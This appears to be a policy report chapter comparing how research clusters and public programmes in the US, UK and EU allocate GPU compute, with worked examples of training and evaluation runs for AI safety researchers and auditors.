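In 2023 the Kempner Institute relied on users to limit large jobs voluntarily. It asked anyone planning to use more than a quarter of the cluster for four hours or longer to choose an interruptible queue, or to check about once an hour that others still had room. The institute's *Cluster Usage Policies* now limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each lab account to 96, except in the interruptible queue, and stop every job after two days. The institute presumably added these limits because fair-share affects only which job starts next. Without them, a lab that found the cluster empty could fill it, and everyone else would have to wait for those jobs to end, whatever their fair-share scores.

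### Budgets and shares compared

A budget makes the year's work easier to plan. A group with 20,000 GPU-hours can promise a funder 50 evaluation runs of 400 GPU-hours each. Under fair-share, the number of runs it can complete depends on how much everyone else runs. Neither arrangement determines when a particular run will start.

Fair-share makes better use of idle machines because a group that has exceeded its share can still run jobs when nobody else wants the GPUs. Operators can turn Slurm's fair-share into a hard limit by switching off the half-life and resetting everyone's recorded use at intervals, such as monthly. SchedMD generally advises against this because the cluster may sit idle. Empire AI avoids the problem with the free, low-priority queue for projects that have used up their allocations.

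Budgets that expire also encourage people to use up their hours before the end of the period, which lengthens the queue for everyone. Fair-share has no expiry date, but it doesn't let users save time either. After three half-lives without a job, a group has recovered most of its priority, and waiting another year would gain it very little. A laboratory that needs a large machine for one month every two years is therefore better off with a budget.

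There is little direct evidence that users rush to spend their hours before they expire. NLR's *Slurm Fairshare Refresher* (2021) reports long queues on Eagle, a supercomputer at a US energy laboratory, but these came in the second and third quarters of the financial year, so they probably weren't caused by hours expiring at the end of the year. Eagle combined the two systems by basing each project's share on the size of its allocation.

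Berzelius, a Swedish machine, also combines allocations with ranking by recent use. According to NSC's *Scheduling policy and limits*, each project has a monthly allocation of GPU-hours, and its jobs rank by how much it has run recently relative to that allocation. Because allocations are monthly, no project can use up a year's worth of hours at once.

### Quotas, preemption and reservations

A quota limits how many GPUs or jobs one user or group can have at a time. A cluster for researchers connected with Stanford's HAI institute has 40 H100s and allows 8 per user and 16 per team, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. Empire AI limits each of its ten member institutions to 96 of the 192 GPUs in its Alpha machine. Two institutions at their limits would use every GPU, although Arias presents the limit as a guarantee that no university's access depends on another's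 projects. If only one institution had work to run, half the GPUs would be idle.

Preemption means stopping a running job to make room for a more urgent one. The interrupted job usually goes back into the queue. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, preempts jobs without notice. It also has a small class of jobs that cannot be preempted, with limits such as one GPU for two days or four GPUs for three hours. The procedure in the University of Chicago's *Submitting Batch Jobs (Slurm Examples)* gives a job five minutes to save its work before the scheduler stops it. The university's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy* allows protection from interruption for one job of at most two hours, at four times the usual fair-share charge.

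A reservation sets GPUs aside for a named project at a fixed time. At the Kempner Institute, a committee decides on each request and may change the dates or the number of GPUs. Its 2024 guidelines restrict reservations to new projects closely related to the institute's mission and too large for Harvard's other facilities. The institute may also pause reservations in the two weeks before major conference deadlines, when many people need the cluster. The UK government also has a right to pause projects on its public machines.

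### A long training run

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 32 days to train on eight H100s. Under a two-day limit, that training must be split into at least 16 jobs, each of which has to wait in the queue. The program must save a checkpoint (a copy of the model and its training state) so that the next job can continue from it. The run also lowers the group's fair-share score, so later jobs may wait longer.

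Queues that can interrupt jobs often have looser limits. Stanford's low-priority queue has almost no quotas and lets jobs run for 14 days, compared with three in the ordinary queue. If the program saves a checkpoint every hour, an interruption loses at most an hour's work, or 64 GPU-hours on 64 GPUs. That loss is small if interruptions happen once a day, but not if they happen every two hours. Berzelius never interrupts a running job, which helps long training runs but can make the next job in the queue wait longer.

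### An evaluation with a deadline

Evaluation runs are often easier to schedule because testers can split them into small jobs that fit into gaps between larger ones. For example, an evaluation of 600 half-hour tests, each on one GPU, would take 19 hours with 16 GPUs, the Kempner limit per user. If the model is so large that each test needs eight GPUs, only two tests can run at once and the evaluation takes just over six days.

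These times don't include the wait for GPUs, and nobody can promise in advance how long that will be. An operator could keep some GPUs free for urgent work, but those GPUs would sit idle for most of the day. Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters* describes a partition for quick tests, with a time limit of around 15 minutes, and says that even four GPUs are a lot to leave mostly idle.

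Fair-share helps an outside auditor because an account with no recent use starts near the top of the queue. A reservation would be safer for an audit with a fixed date, but the Kempner rules would make one hard to get. Outside collaborators need a faculty sponsor and the committee's approval. Projects with reservations must also publish their model weights, code and data, which an auditor testing a company's unreleased model could hardly agree to do. Any exception for restricted data needs approval beforehand.

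## How do United States programmes allocate public compute?

Researchers in the United States who need more computing than their institutions provide can apply to three public sources. ACCESS allocates time on machines at many university centres for work in any field. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) covers only AI work and includes resources donated by companies. The Department of Energy runs some of the country's largest machines and awards time on them through its own programmes.

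### The four sizes of ACCESS project

ACCESS tries to match the effort of writing a proposal to the amount of computing requested. It offers four sizes of project, which its *Project Types* compares, and requires more paperwork for each larger size. The A100-hours in the table are based on Anvil's rate of 67 credits per A100-hour.

| | Explore | Discover | Accelerate | Maximize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
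| Credit limit | 400,000 | 1,500,000 | 3,000,000 | None; awards are in each machine's own units |
| A100-hours on Anvil | 6,000 | 22,400 | 44,800 | Varies |
| Main document | Short summary | 1 page | 3 pages | Up to 10 pages, plus performance data |
| Reviewer | Staff of the computing centres | Staff of the computing centres | Expert panel and centre staff | Expert panel and centre staff |
| Decision | Usually within 2 weeks | Usually within 2 weeks | Usually within 2 weeks | 6 to 13 weeks, twice a year |

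Every ACCESS applicant supplies a CV. The University of Michigan estimates that an Explore request takes 10 to 20 minutes to fill in. Explore suits people who want to try out a machine, write a thesis or teach a small class. Discover applicants add a page on the aims of the work and the kind of chips, storage and software it needs. Centre staff check that the applicant is eligible and that the machines suit the work. ACCESS does not review the science again if a scientifically reviewed grant already supports the project.

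Accelerate applicants have to be more exact. In *Prepare Requests*, ACCESS asks them to estimate the GPU-hours they need, break the total down by computation, and show that their team can do the work. A panel of volunteers from universities, laboratories and companies reviews the requests and may recommend a Discover award instead. Panel members serve for about three years.

For Maximize, the applicant also provides up to five pages of measurements showing how fast the software runs and how well it scales to more processors. Applicants for the machines in greatest demand should take these measurements on the machine they are requesting. The panel may reject a request that lacks the measurements or does not describe the other computing resources available to the group. Most reductions and refusals, however, happen because the applicant justifies the amount requested poorly.

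The panel judges Maximize requests without considering how much machine time is available. When its recommendations far exceed what the centres can supply, ACCESS applies a formula that cuts large awards by more than small ones and favours projects with National Science Foundation (NSF) grants. A privately funded group could therefore lose more of its recommended time than an NSF-funded group with an equally good review.

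These requirements come from older kinds of scientific computing, in which a group often runs the same program for years and knows how much compute each run needs. *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (Deems, 2026) acknowledges that estimates for AI work are less precise, but says this is "not the same as 'no way to know'". A group can get an Explore project first, time a few short runs, and base the larger request on the results. ACCESS recommends starting small even to researchers who already know they will need Maximize.

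### Half the credits at a time

ACCESS issues at most half of the credits at the start of an Explore, Discover or Accelerate project. The researcher gets the rest after submitting a progress report of up to three pages on the work so far, the use of the machines, any publications under way and the plan for the remaining credits.

ACCESS's policies do not give a reason for splitting awards into two halves. In practice, a project that stalls, or that asked for more than it needed, never collects its second half. ACCESS also receives results while the researcher still has a reason to report them. The split presumably also reduces the number of unspent credits, and so the risk that many researchers try to exchange them for time on the same machine at once.

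The first half of a project's credits can be too small for AI training. The earlier training run on 64 GPUs would use about 205,000 credits on Anvil, but an Explore project starts with 200,000, so the group would have to submit its report before the run was complete. The group would do better to apply for Discover, which starts with 750,000. Training Khandelwal and colleagues' largest model on eight A100s would use about 990,000 credits, more than a Discover project starts with.

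Evaluation runs fit more easily. The earlier series of 600 half-hour tests, each on eight GPUs, uses 2,400 GPU-hours. That is about 161,000 credits on Anvil, which the first half of an Explore project's credits would cover. A safety researcher could get that much with a summary and a CV, if a centre with suitable GPUs accepts the credit exchange.

A project that runs out of credits can move to a larger allocation, but ACCESS subtracts what the project has already used. Half of the Discover limit is 750,000 credits, so a project that has used all 400,000 Explore credits starts Discover with 350,000. ACCESS also limits each funding award to 3 million credits over its lifetime, which on Anvil would run five A100s continuously for a year. Beyond that, the researcher has to apply for Maximize, where awards usually last 12 months.

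### How long approval takes

Two weeks is a cautious estimate for the smaller projects. Deems, who formerly led the ACCESS allocations team, reports that ACCESS took a median of 0.65 days to decide a request in 2024 and that it approves 91% of projects. A typical project took nine days from starting its application to first using a machine, down from nearly 13 in 2022. Five of the nine days came after the centre had approved the exchange of credits, so the researchers probably caused some of the delay themselves.

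These medians combine all requests. If most are for Explore projects, as seems likely, they are a poor guide to how long a panel takes to review an Accelerate request. The nine-day total adds up the medians for separate steps, and a project that is slow at one step may well be slow at others.

Maximize has a fixed timetable. The next request window runs from 15 December 2026 to 31 January 2027, the panel meets on 8 March, and projects start on 1 April. A group that realised in August 2026 that it needed Maximize had just missed the previous window and would wait about eight months for its hours. An auditor who must report within weeks of a model's release could use only the smaller projects.

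### Who may apply to ACCESS

The leader of an ACCESS project must work in the United States, at graduate-student level or above, for a university, a non-profit research organisation, a federally funded laboratory or a company. Graduate students can lead Explore and Discover projects with a letter from their adviser. Projects can be in any field, with funding from any source or none. If a researcher has no reviewed grant, the reviewers judge the science as well as the computing plan. That researcher can have only one research project, which ACCESS renews a year at a time for up to five years.

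In 2025, ACCESS stopped allowing unaffiliated researchers to lead or join projects. Its *Important update* (2025) announced that project leaders and users must have an email address that matches their institution. A self-employed safety researcher on a personal grant therefore cannot use the machines, even if a professor wants to add them to a university project. Researchers at a small safety non-profit can apply if the organisation is directly associated with research or education.

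ACCESS lets foreign colleagues use a project's hours, subject to US security lists, but an American researcher has to lead the project and do a substantial part of the work. It does not accept a leader who is standing in for someone abroad.

ACCESS also requires projects to aim to publish their results. It does not support proprietary or confidential work, and it publishes each approved project's title, abstract and leader's name. Most academic safety research can easily meet these conditions, but an audit of a company's unreleased model usually can't. A commercial auditor would have to show in advance that it was free to publish.

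### The NAIRR pilot

In January 2023 a federal task force published a plan for a national AI research resource. A presidential order that October gave the government 90 days to launch a pilot, which NSF opened in January 2024. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners took part. The partners contribute computing, data, models, software and expertise in kind.

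Deems notes that most ACCESS machines are also available through NAIRR, which adds private contributions that ACCESS lacks. His list of these includes cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, GPU systems from NVIDIA, training hardware from the chip company Cerebras, and model services from Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher who wants to test a commercial model can therefore apply for donated access to it, though the donor decides what to offer.

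The pilot has three kinds of project:

- **Start-Up** projects give a small, fixed amount of computing on the strength of a short description, within two weeks.
- **Pilot** projects are the standard award for research and require a three-page proposal.
- **Classroom** projects provide computing for courses on AI.

Jetstream2 offers more computing through NAIRR awards than through a standard ACCESS allocation, because AI work uses so many GPU-hours. The larger award takes longer to get. Deems estimates that reviewing a request takes six to eight weeks, although the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations* puts it at about a month. He recommends ACCESS for long-term work and NAIRR for short AI projects that will produce results soon. NAIRR requests should fit the programme's current focus areas, whereas ACCESS has no preferred subjects.

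Eligibility for the NAIRR Pilot is slightly narrower than for ACCESS. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists universities, non-profits, government agencies and federally funded laboratories, along with start-ups and small businesses that have federal grants. Each contributor can add its own conditions, so a team may qualify for the programme but not for the machine it wants.

The pilot grew faster after its first 18 months. NSF counted more than 400 research teams and educators at that point, and *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives about 900, in all 50 states, after two and a half years. Roughly 500 therefore joined in the last 12 months, compared with about 270 a year until then. NSF gives a lower figure, over 800 research projects, probably because it leaves out some of the teaching. Neither count measures how many hours each team received, so a class with a few cloud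 accounts counts as much as a laboratory that trained a large model.

### What the Operations Center will do

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an Operations Center to help turn the pilot into a permanent programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the Operations Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner, and NSF has awarded $35 million over five years.

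The two centres will build a single website where researchers can find and request computing, data and models. They will also coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that provide these resources, train and support users, and set up a forum for complaints and suggestions. They will gradually take over tasks that separate teams carried out during the pilot. NSF will review their performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

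The award does not pay for the machines that researchers will use. NSF's call for proposals ruled out buying or running them, as well as holding competitions to choose and fund new ones. The supply of GPU-hours will therefore depend on other federal budgets and on what companies continue to donate. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, expects NAIRR users to get large-scale computing from NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a separate project that his centre also leads.

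NSF funds ACCESS in a similar way. NSF's *Advanced Cyberinfrastructure Coordination Ecosystem*, the original call for proposals, offered $57.5 million for five awards, which pay for services such as allocations, user support and measuring use. Separating coordination from hardware lets a programme add a machine without building a new application system. It also means a better website can attract more applicants for the same number of GPUs. At the purchase price Khandelwal and colleagues found, the $35 million would have bought only about 1,400 A100s, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

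A small coordinating body also has limited power over its suppliers. If a company withdraws its donation, the Operations Center can direct researchers to another provider but has no budget to replace the lost compute hours. Research teams that most need that company's model would have the fewest alternatives.

### The Department of Energy's machines

The Department of Energy allocates time on its largest supercomputers through three routes. INCITE is a competition for large projects from any field of science. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) favours work that serves the department's mission, such as energy research. The directors of the computing centres award the remaining time at their discretion, often to groups that are testing their software before a larger application.

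The Department of Energy (DOE) expects INCITE and ALCC projects to use their time steadily. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, an ALCC project that has used less than 10% of its allocation by 1 November 2026 loses a quarter of its unused balance, and one that has used between 10% and 25% loses 15%. For example, an ALCC project that has used 8,000 of its 100,000 node-hours by that date loses 23,000 of the remaining 92,000, leaving 69,000. The department will check usage again on 1 March 2027.

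The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs some of these machines, is more flexible. Under ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, an INCITE project that has used less than 15% of its time by 1 May may lose up to 15% of the unused balance. Staff discuss each case with the project's leaders first.

In ACCESS, by contrast, a slow project normally keeps its hours until the allocation ends, then forfeits any left. The department's rule keeps its machines busier by returning idle hours to the pool while others can still use them, and it reduces the rush at the end of the year. But it is less suited to work that comes in bursts. A team that planned to evaluate a new open model on its release in December would have used almost nothing by 1 November, and would lose a quarter of its hours just before it needed them. Safety researchers could avoid this by running preparatory experiments early,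 if they have any worth running.

### Safety research in these programmes

AI safety research is eligible for both ACCESS and NAIRR. ACCESS accepts any subject, and one of NAIRR's four official goals is to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust". Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Researchers need the model's weights for this work, and usually GPUs they can control, so public machines suit it well.

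It is harder to establish how much safety research the programmes have supported. NSF and the San Diego centre announced only totals for the pilot, with no breakdown by subject. The fourth goal could cover both a project on trust in medical software and one on deception by language models, but it reserves no hours for either. Anyone could roughly count the safety projects in ACCESS by reading the public abstracts, although the credits awarded would not show how many GPU-hours each project used.

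Grant decisions also affect access, because a researcher with several reviewed grants can have several ACCESS projects. Government Executive reports that NSF began terminating grants on a large scale in April 2025, after government investigators judged them too focused on diversity, and that some of those grants were for research on detecting deepfakes. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A safety researcher without a grant can still apply to ACCESS, but only for a single project and with a fuller review.

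### Who receives the time

Allen and Taufer report that universities in the top US category for research activity (R1) accounted for about 71% of users of the national machines and roughly three-quarters of computing time between 2014 and 2023.

If R1 researchers were 71% of users and had 75% of the time, each used on average only about a fifth more than a user from elsewhere. The concentration therefore comes mostly from who becomes a user, and less from how much time each one receives. R1 universities employ many of the country's researchers, so some concentration would occur under any rules. They also have staff who know the programmes and can help with a proposal.

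Most of the period also predates ACCESS, which began in 2022. The short Explore form might since have brought in more people from smaller institutions. Allen and Taufer say that ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, but an institution counts even if it has only one user. White and colleagues found that a tenth of users did about 90% of the scheduled computing. If that is still true, many new small projects would hardly change who uses most of the hours.

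Some centres reserve time for less wealthy institutions. According to its *Types of Delta Allocations*, NCSA allocates 90% of Delta to ACCESS, 5% to researchers in Illinois and 1% to a group that includes historically Black colleges and universities in states with little federal research funding. The 1% guarantees these institutions some access but is too small to affect the national figures much.

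The NSF award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027, when many of its current projects will still be running. When ACCESS replaced XSEDE, it honoured existing awards until their current periods ended, then moved the projects into its own four project sizes. A safety group that starts a three-year project now will depend on the next programme doing the same.

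## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union allocate public compute?

The UK and the EU both offer researchers and small firms free time on public AI supercomputers. The UK does this through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), and the EU through AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with staff who help people use it. Applicants to either programme request GPU-hours on a particular machine, so neither programme needs a common unit like the ACCESS credit.

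### The AIRR machines

AIRR has two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-generation GPU with an ordinary processor. It is roughly as large as the first six resources in the American NAIRR pilot combined. If every chip ran all year, it would supply about 48 million GPU-hours.

The other machine, Zenith, is at the University of Cambridge and was built with help from AMD and Dell. In January 2026 the government promised £36 million for new AMD chips at Cambridge, which would raise AIRR's capacity there sixfold by the spring, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). Zenith seems to be the result, but applicants could not request it until 15 October. It replaced Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to *AIRR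 advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Most AI software was written for Nvidia chips, so a team that moves from Isambard-AI to Zenith may have to adapt its code.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on the first official evaluation of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), by the consultancy London Economics. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two-fifths of all users said that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services, though they received the compute for free and so had some reason to rate it favourably. There was enough capacity for everyone during the period studied, but the consultants saw signs that demand was beginning to strain it as the government gave startups more computing time.

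A second consultancy, Technopolis, forecast that British demand for AI compute would rise from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure is hard to believe, because Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand. That would be at least 5 billion GPU-hours a year, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. The two estimates probably measure different things, and the forecast is a weak basis for planning.

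The UK government plans to expand its public compute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invites organisations to host a £750 million machine, whose first phase should open in early 2028. Part of the money is for chips designed to run trained models, which would suit evaluation runs. The government will control who may use the machine, whichever organisation hosts it.

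### The routes into AIRR

| Route | Compute per project | Time to use it | Who can apply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Researchers in UK universities, firms and other organisations | Open |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Small and medium UK firms | Open |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | UK universities, firms, public bodies and others | Closed 17 July 2026 |
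| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | Not specified | A few UK startups | Round closed |
| Cloud access call | Up to £400,000 of cloud credits | Not specified | Small and medium UK firms | Closed 24 July 2026 |

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, runs AIRR's general routes with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which took over the programme in 2026. The government's summary, *AI Research Resource*, lists only the Gateway and Rapid Access routes.

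Gateway suits first-time users and people who want to test their code before applying for more compute. Under the terms in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, staff carry out a short review, with decisions every fortnight and access about a month after the application. They ask what is new about the project, what it will produce and how it serves government priorities. They then sort applications into tiers and draw lots if they cannot meet every request in a tier, with priority for people who have not used AIRR before.

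Ten thousand GPU-hours would keep between four and five GPUs running continuously for three months. The earlier series of 600 tests, at 2,400 GPU-hours, would use about a quarter of that allocation. A project that has used over 90% of its award can ask once for another 50%. UKRI's suggested topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and algorithms that explain their decisions, so much safety research should qualify.

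Some of Gateway's conditions are awkward for auditors. The project leader's contract with an organisation must last longer than the project, and everyone on the team needs an official email address, which rules out most freelance researchers. The award starts as soon as staff approve it, or on a date up to a month after the application. The leader cannot postpone it, so an auditor can't obtain hours in advance and hold them until a company releases a model.

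Rapid Access gives small and medium firms twice as much compute in half the time. UKRI reviews applications weekly and aims to provide access within two weeks. As recently as November 2025, it reviewed them monthly and aimed to provide access within two months. The route is for developing AI products before they reach the market, so a small auditing company could probably use it to build a testing tool but might struggle to justify using it to test a client's finished model.

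Larger awards have come through separate calls that open for a limited time. The Innovator route, which closed in January 2026, gave between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours. *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science* offered between 200,000 and 1 million to researchers in priority fields. The *AI open access call* (2026) covered both ranges and allowed up to 1.4 million per project, enough to run 160 GPUs for a year. Its total budget was 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year, so five projects of the maximum size would have used most of it.

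Open Access supported AI for science in fields such as fusion energy, materials, medicine and quantum technology. AI safety was not a priority area. A safety researcher could have tried applying under "AI for scientific discovery", which included new algorithms and software tools, but would have competed against proposals that matched the call better. Open Access also required the leader of an academic project to be a lecturer or above, whereas a research software engineer can lead a Gateway project.

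Sovereign AI is a government-backed venture fund that invests in British AI startups and can give them AIRR time. It looks for companies that are strategically important to the country and have a real need for compute. Its focus areas include "trust & assurance", which might cover a firm that tests AI systems. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* invites startups to apply but also says the round is closed, so founders may want to check before preparing an application.

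In the first three months of this offer, more than 200 startups requested over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need 17 months to supply that much if it did nothing else. The fund responded by doubling the compute available to startups, but it gave no total, so the share of requests it can now meet is unclear. Because the compute is free, startups have a strong incentive to request a lot of it, and they may well have asked for more than they could have used.

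The cloud call was a pilot that offered firms computing time bought from commercial providers. Firms had one week in July to apply, and BIST planned to choose about 20, at a total cost of up to £8 million. If far too many applied, BIST would first screen them for national benefit and ability to deliver, then hold a ballot. The *Cloud access call* (2026) also offered help from software engineers at the Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, which a small firm may need as much as the computing time.

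### How Open Access selected projects

Open Access used distributed peer review, in which the applicants review each other's proposals. The process had six steps:

1. UKRI checked that each applicant was eligible and that the project fitted the call.
2. It divided the applications into pools and sent each applicant up to five proposals from a pool other than their own.
3. The applicants had three to four weeks to read the proposals, give each one between one and five stars, and write comments.
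4. UKRI sorted the proposals into three tiers according to the reviews.
5. Proposals in the top tier received compute first. If a pool's budget was too small for all of them, UKRI drew lots.
6. Any compute left in the pool went to the middle tier, again by lot, until the budget ran out.

Staff at UKRI and BIST made the final decision. The reviewers judged how well a proposal fitted the priority areas, how ambitious it was, whether the team had used GPUs before and needed more to make progress, and how the team would handle ethical questions. In the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, UKRI advises reviewers to write at least 250 words on each proposal and forbids them from using generative AI. It sends their comments to the applicant unedited. UKRI rejects the proposal of any reviewer who submits reviews late or consistently gives poor scores without reasons.

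Suppose a pool has 2 million GPU-hours. The top-tier proposals request 1.2 million in total, so all of them succeed. The middle tier has eight proposals for 400,000 each, but the remaining 800,000 GPU-hours cover only two, so UKRI draws lots and each proposal has a one-in-four chance. If the top tier had requested 3 million, UKRI would have drawn lots among the top-tier proposals and the middle tier would have received nothing. Proposals in the bottom tier never enter a draw.

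### The case for review by applicants

The main argument for having applicants review each other's proposals is that funders struggle to find enough reviewers. If every applicant reviews five proposals, the supply of reviews grows with the number of applications. In guidelines for a call on explainable AI, UKRI (2026) adds that applicants already know the call's scope and criteria, and that their work relieves its regular reviewers. UKRI also expects faster decisions because it does not have to recruit reviewers or convene a panel.

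The total effort may not fall, however. Five careful reviews at three hours each would take two working days, and a team asking for 50,000 GPU-hours must write as many reviews as a team asking for 1.4 million. UKRI acknowledges that this is hard on part-time staff and early-career researchers. In the explainable AI call, it lets other team members do the reviewing.

UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025) explains, in the rules for the Innovator route, that the pools are meant to stop applicants from marking down their rivals. Each pool has its own budget, so applicants who give a low score to a proposal in another pool do not free any compute for their own, which removes the direct incentive to cheat. A researcher might still want a competing laboratory to go without compute, but the organisers reject unsupported scores, and several people review each proposal.

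A drawback of separate budgets is that when one pool contains many excellent proposals, some can lose in a draw while weaker ones succeed in another pool. Large requests make this worse. With four pools of 2 million GPU-hours each, a single award of 1.4 million would use 70% of a pool. UKRI staff make the final decision, so they can correct an extreme result, but each correction restores some of the discretion that the method was meant to reduce.

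Reviewers' expertise is a harder problem because the call covered subjects from fusion to medicine, and UKRI warns reviewers that they may receive proposals from outside their discipline. A materials scientist can tell whether a medical proposal is clear and whether the team has used GPUs, but not always whether the medical question is worth asking. Applicants also have to show their unpublished plans to reviewers who may work on similar problems. UKRI's confidentiality rules prohibit reviewers from using what they read, but a breach would be hard to detect.

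In the rules for a fellowship scheme on AI and research methods, UKRI (2025) reports "positive results so far" from having applicants rather than a panel assess proposals at the European Southern Observatory and the Volkswagen Foundation. It also mentions a trial at the Dutch Research Council, but gives no figures for any of the three. The observatory is the closest comparison because its applicants compete for telescope nights, which, like GPU-hours, are limited and lost if unused. UKRI also cites two British reviews of research funding, from 2022 and 2023, but these recommended trying a variety of assessment methods, which is weaker support than evidence that applicants choose better projects than a panel would.

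UKRI changed how it chose reviewers. In its guidance for the Innovator route, issued on 7 November 2025, UKRI (2025) promised two reviewers from the AI and supercomputing community for each application. The rules for review by applicants are dated 17 November. UKRI presumably found it harder to find outside reviewers than it had expected.

### The case for drawing lots

Reviewers can usually separate strong proposals from weak ones, but their scores are too rough to rank twenty good proposals. If a panel ranks them anyway, their order near the cut-off may depend on which reviewers happened to read which proposal. A random draw among those proposals is hardly more arbitrary than the ranking, takes a few minutes, and cannot favour well-known laboratories. UKRI stresses that a proposal must pass a quality threshold before it can enter the draw.

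This argument is stronger for the top tier than for the middle one. UKRI describes every proposal in the draw as highly competitive, but its scale defines three stars as a good application with weaknesses. If many middle-tier proposals fit that description, another round of review might find real differences between them. UKRI's AIRR guidance cites no trial in which proposals chosen by lot did as well as those chosen by rank.

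ACCESS would trim its largest awards by formula, whereas a draw gives some projects their full request and others nothing. A draw may waste less compute when the projects are AI training runs, because half the compute for a training run often produces a half-trained model. Evaluation runs are easier to shrink, because a team that planned 1,000 tests could usually learn something from 500.

A draw is a poor way to allocate compute for audits, because an auditor who has promised a report by a fixed date cannot depend on a one-in-four chance, however good the proposal is. The same problem arises with Gateway when it is oversubscribed, and UKRI does not carry unsuccessful applications over to the next fortnight.

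### How much of a project a firm must fund

AIRR charges users nothing, but a firm that receives free compute from the state receives a subsidy. British law limits such subsidies, so UKRI caps the compute at a percentage of the project's total eligible costs, and the firm has to fund the rest. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the cap is 70% for small firms and 60% for medium-sized ones. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, theVALUES are 45% and 35%. Large firms can use Gateway, with caps of 50% and 25% for the same two categories of work.

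The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026) values 160,000 AIRR GPU-hours at just over £500,000, or about £3.13 each. At that rate, a small firm that uses 20,000 GPU-hours through Rapid Access for industrial research receives compute worth £62,500. If the compute may make up at most 70% of the project's cost, the project must cost at least £89,300, and the firm must spend £26,800 of its own money. The table shows what the same compute would require under each cap.

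| Firm and activity | Cap on compute | Minimum project cost | Minimum from the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, industrial research | 70% | £89,300 | £26,800 |
| Medium, industrial research | 60% | £104,200 | £41,700 |
| Small, experimental development | 45% | £138,900 | £76,400 |
| Medium, experimental development | 35% | £178,600 | £116,100 |

The small firm's contribution nearly triples if UKRI classifies the work as experimental development. Spending on software development and on training staff in AI can count towards the contribution, so a firm that already employs engineers on the project may meet the requirement without spending anything extra. An award at the top of the Open Access range, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would be worth about £4.4 million, and a small firm would have to contribute nearly £1.9 million even under the most generous cap. Few startups could contribute that much,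 and the cap may limit them more than the competition does.

Universities are exempt from the caps. Organisations without academic status are exempt only if they do fundamental research, which AIRR supports only at recognised research organisations. A charity that audits AI models could therefore face the same caps as a company, depending on how UKRI classifies it. If the charity had a small budget and ran large tests, it would have trouble staying within the caps, because compute might be most of what the project needs.

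### When the government can pause a project

Under the Open Access terms, UKRI and BIST may pause any project's access to make room for high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements". They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling. The terms don't define an urgent requirement or limit how long a pause can last.

A pause does little harm to a training run that saves checkpoints, provided the project gets its lost time back. It does more harm to an evaluation with a deadline. If the government paused an eight-week audit for three weeks, the auditor would have to report late or run fewer tests. The clause could also help safety testing if the urgent requirement were to examine a dangerous new model. The government's own AI safety body would be most likely to benefit, though it already has priority access to AIRR.

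Large public machines need some rule of this kind, since the alternative is to keep chips idle for emergencies. But the Open Access terms leave the decision entirely to the government. An outside auditor whose findings might embarrass a ministry would prefer a machine that the ministry cannot switch off, even if nobody ever misuses that power.

### The EuroHPC AI Factories

The EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). Its *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three open routes for industry, and a separate route serves science.

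| Route | Compute | Maximum length | Time to decide | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small amounts, set for each machine | Short | 2 working days | Small firms, startups and beginners |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 4 working days | Small firms and startups with some experience |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 year | About 10 days, after one of two monthly deadlines | Firms with large AI models and applications |
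| AI for science | A fixed allocation | 6 or 12 months | 1 month, after a periodic deadline | Researchers, firms and public bodies in EU-funded projects |

Playground is first-come, first-served. Applicants submit a short form, and staff check only that the applicant is eligible and that the project will run on the machine, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access AI Factories*. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes similar terms for Fast Lane, which takes larger projects and provides expert support from the AI Factory the applicant selects. Both routes take applications at any time, while Large Scale has two deadlines a month, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*.

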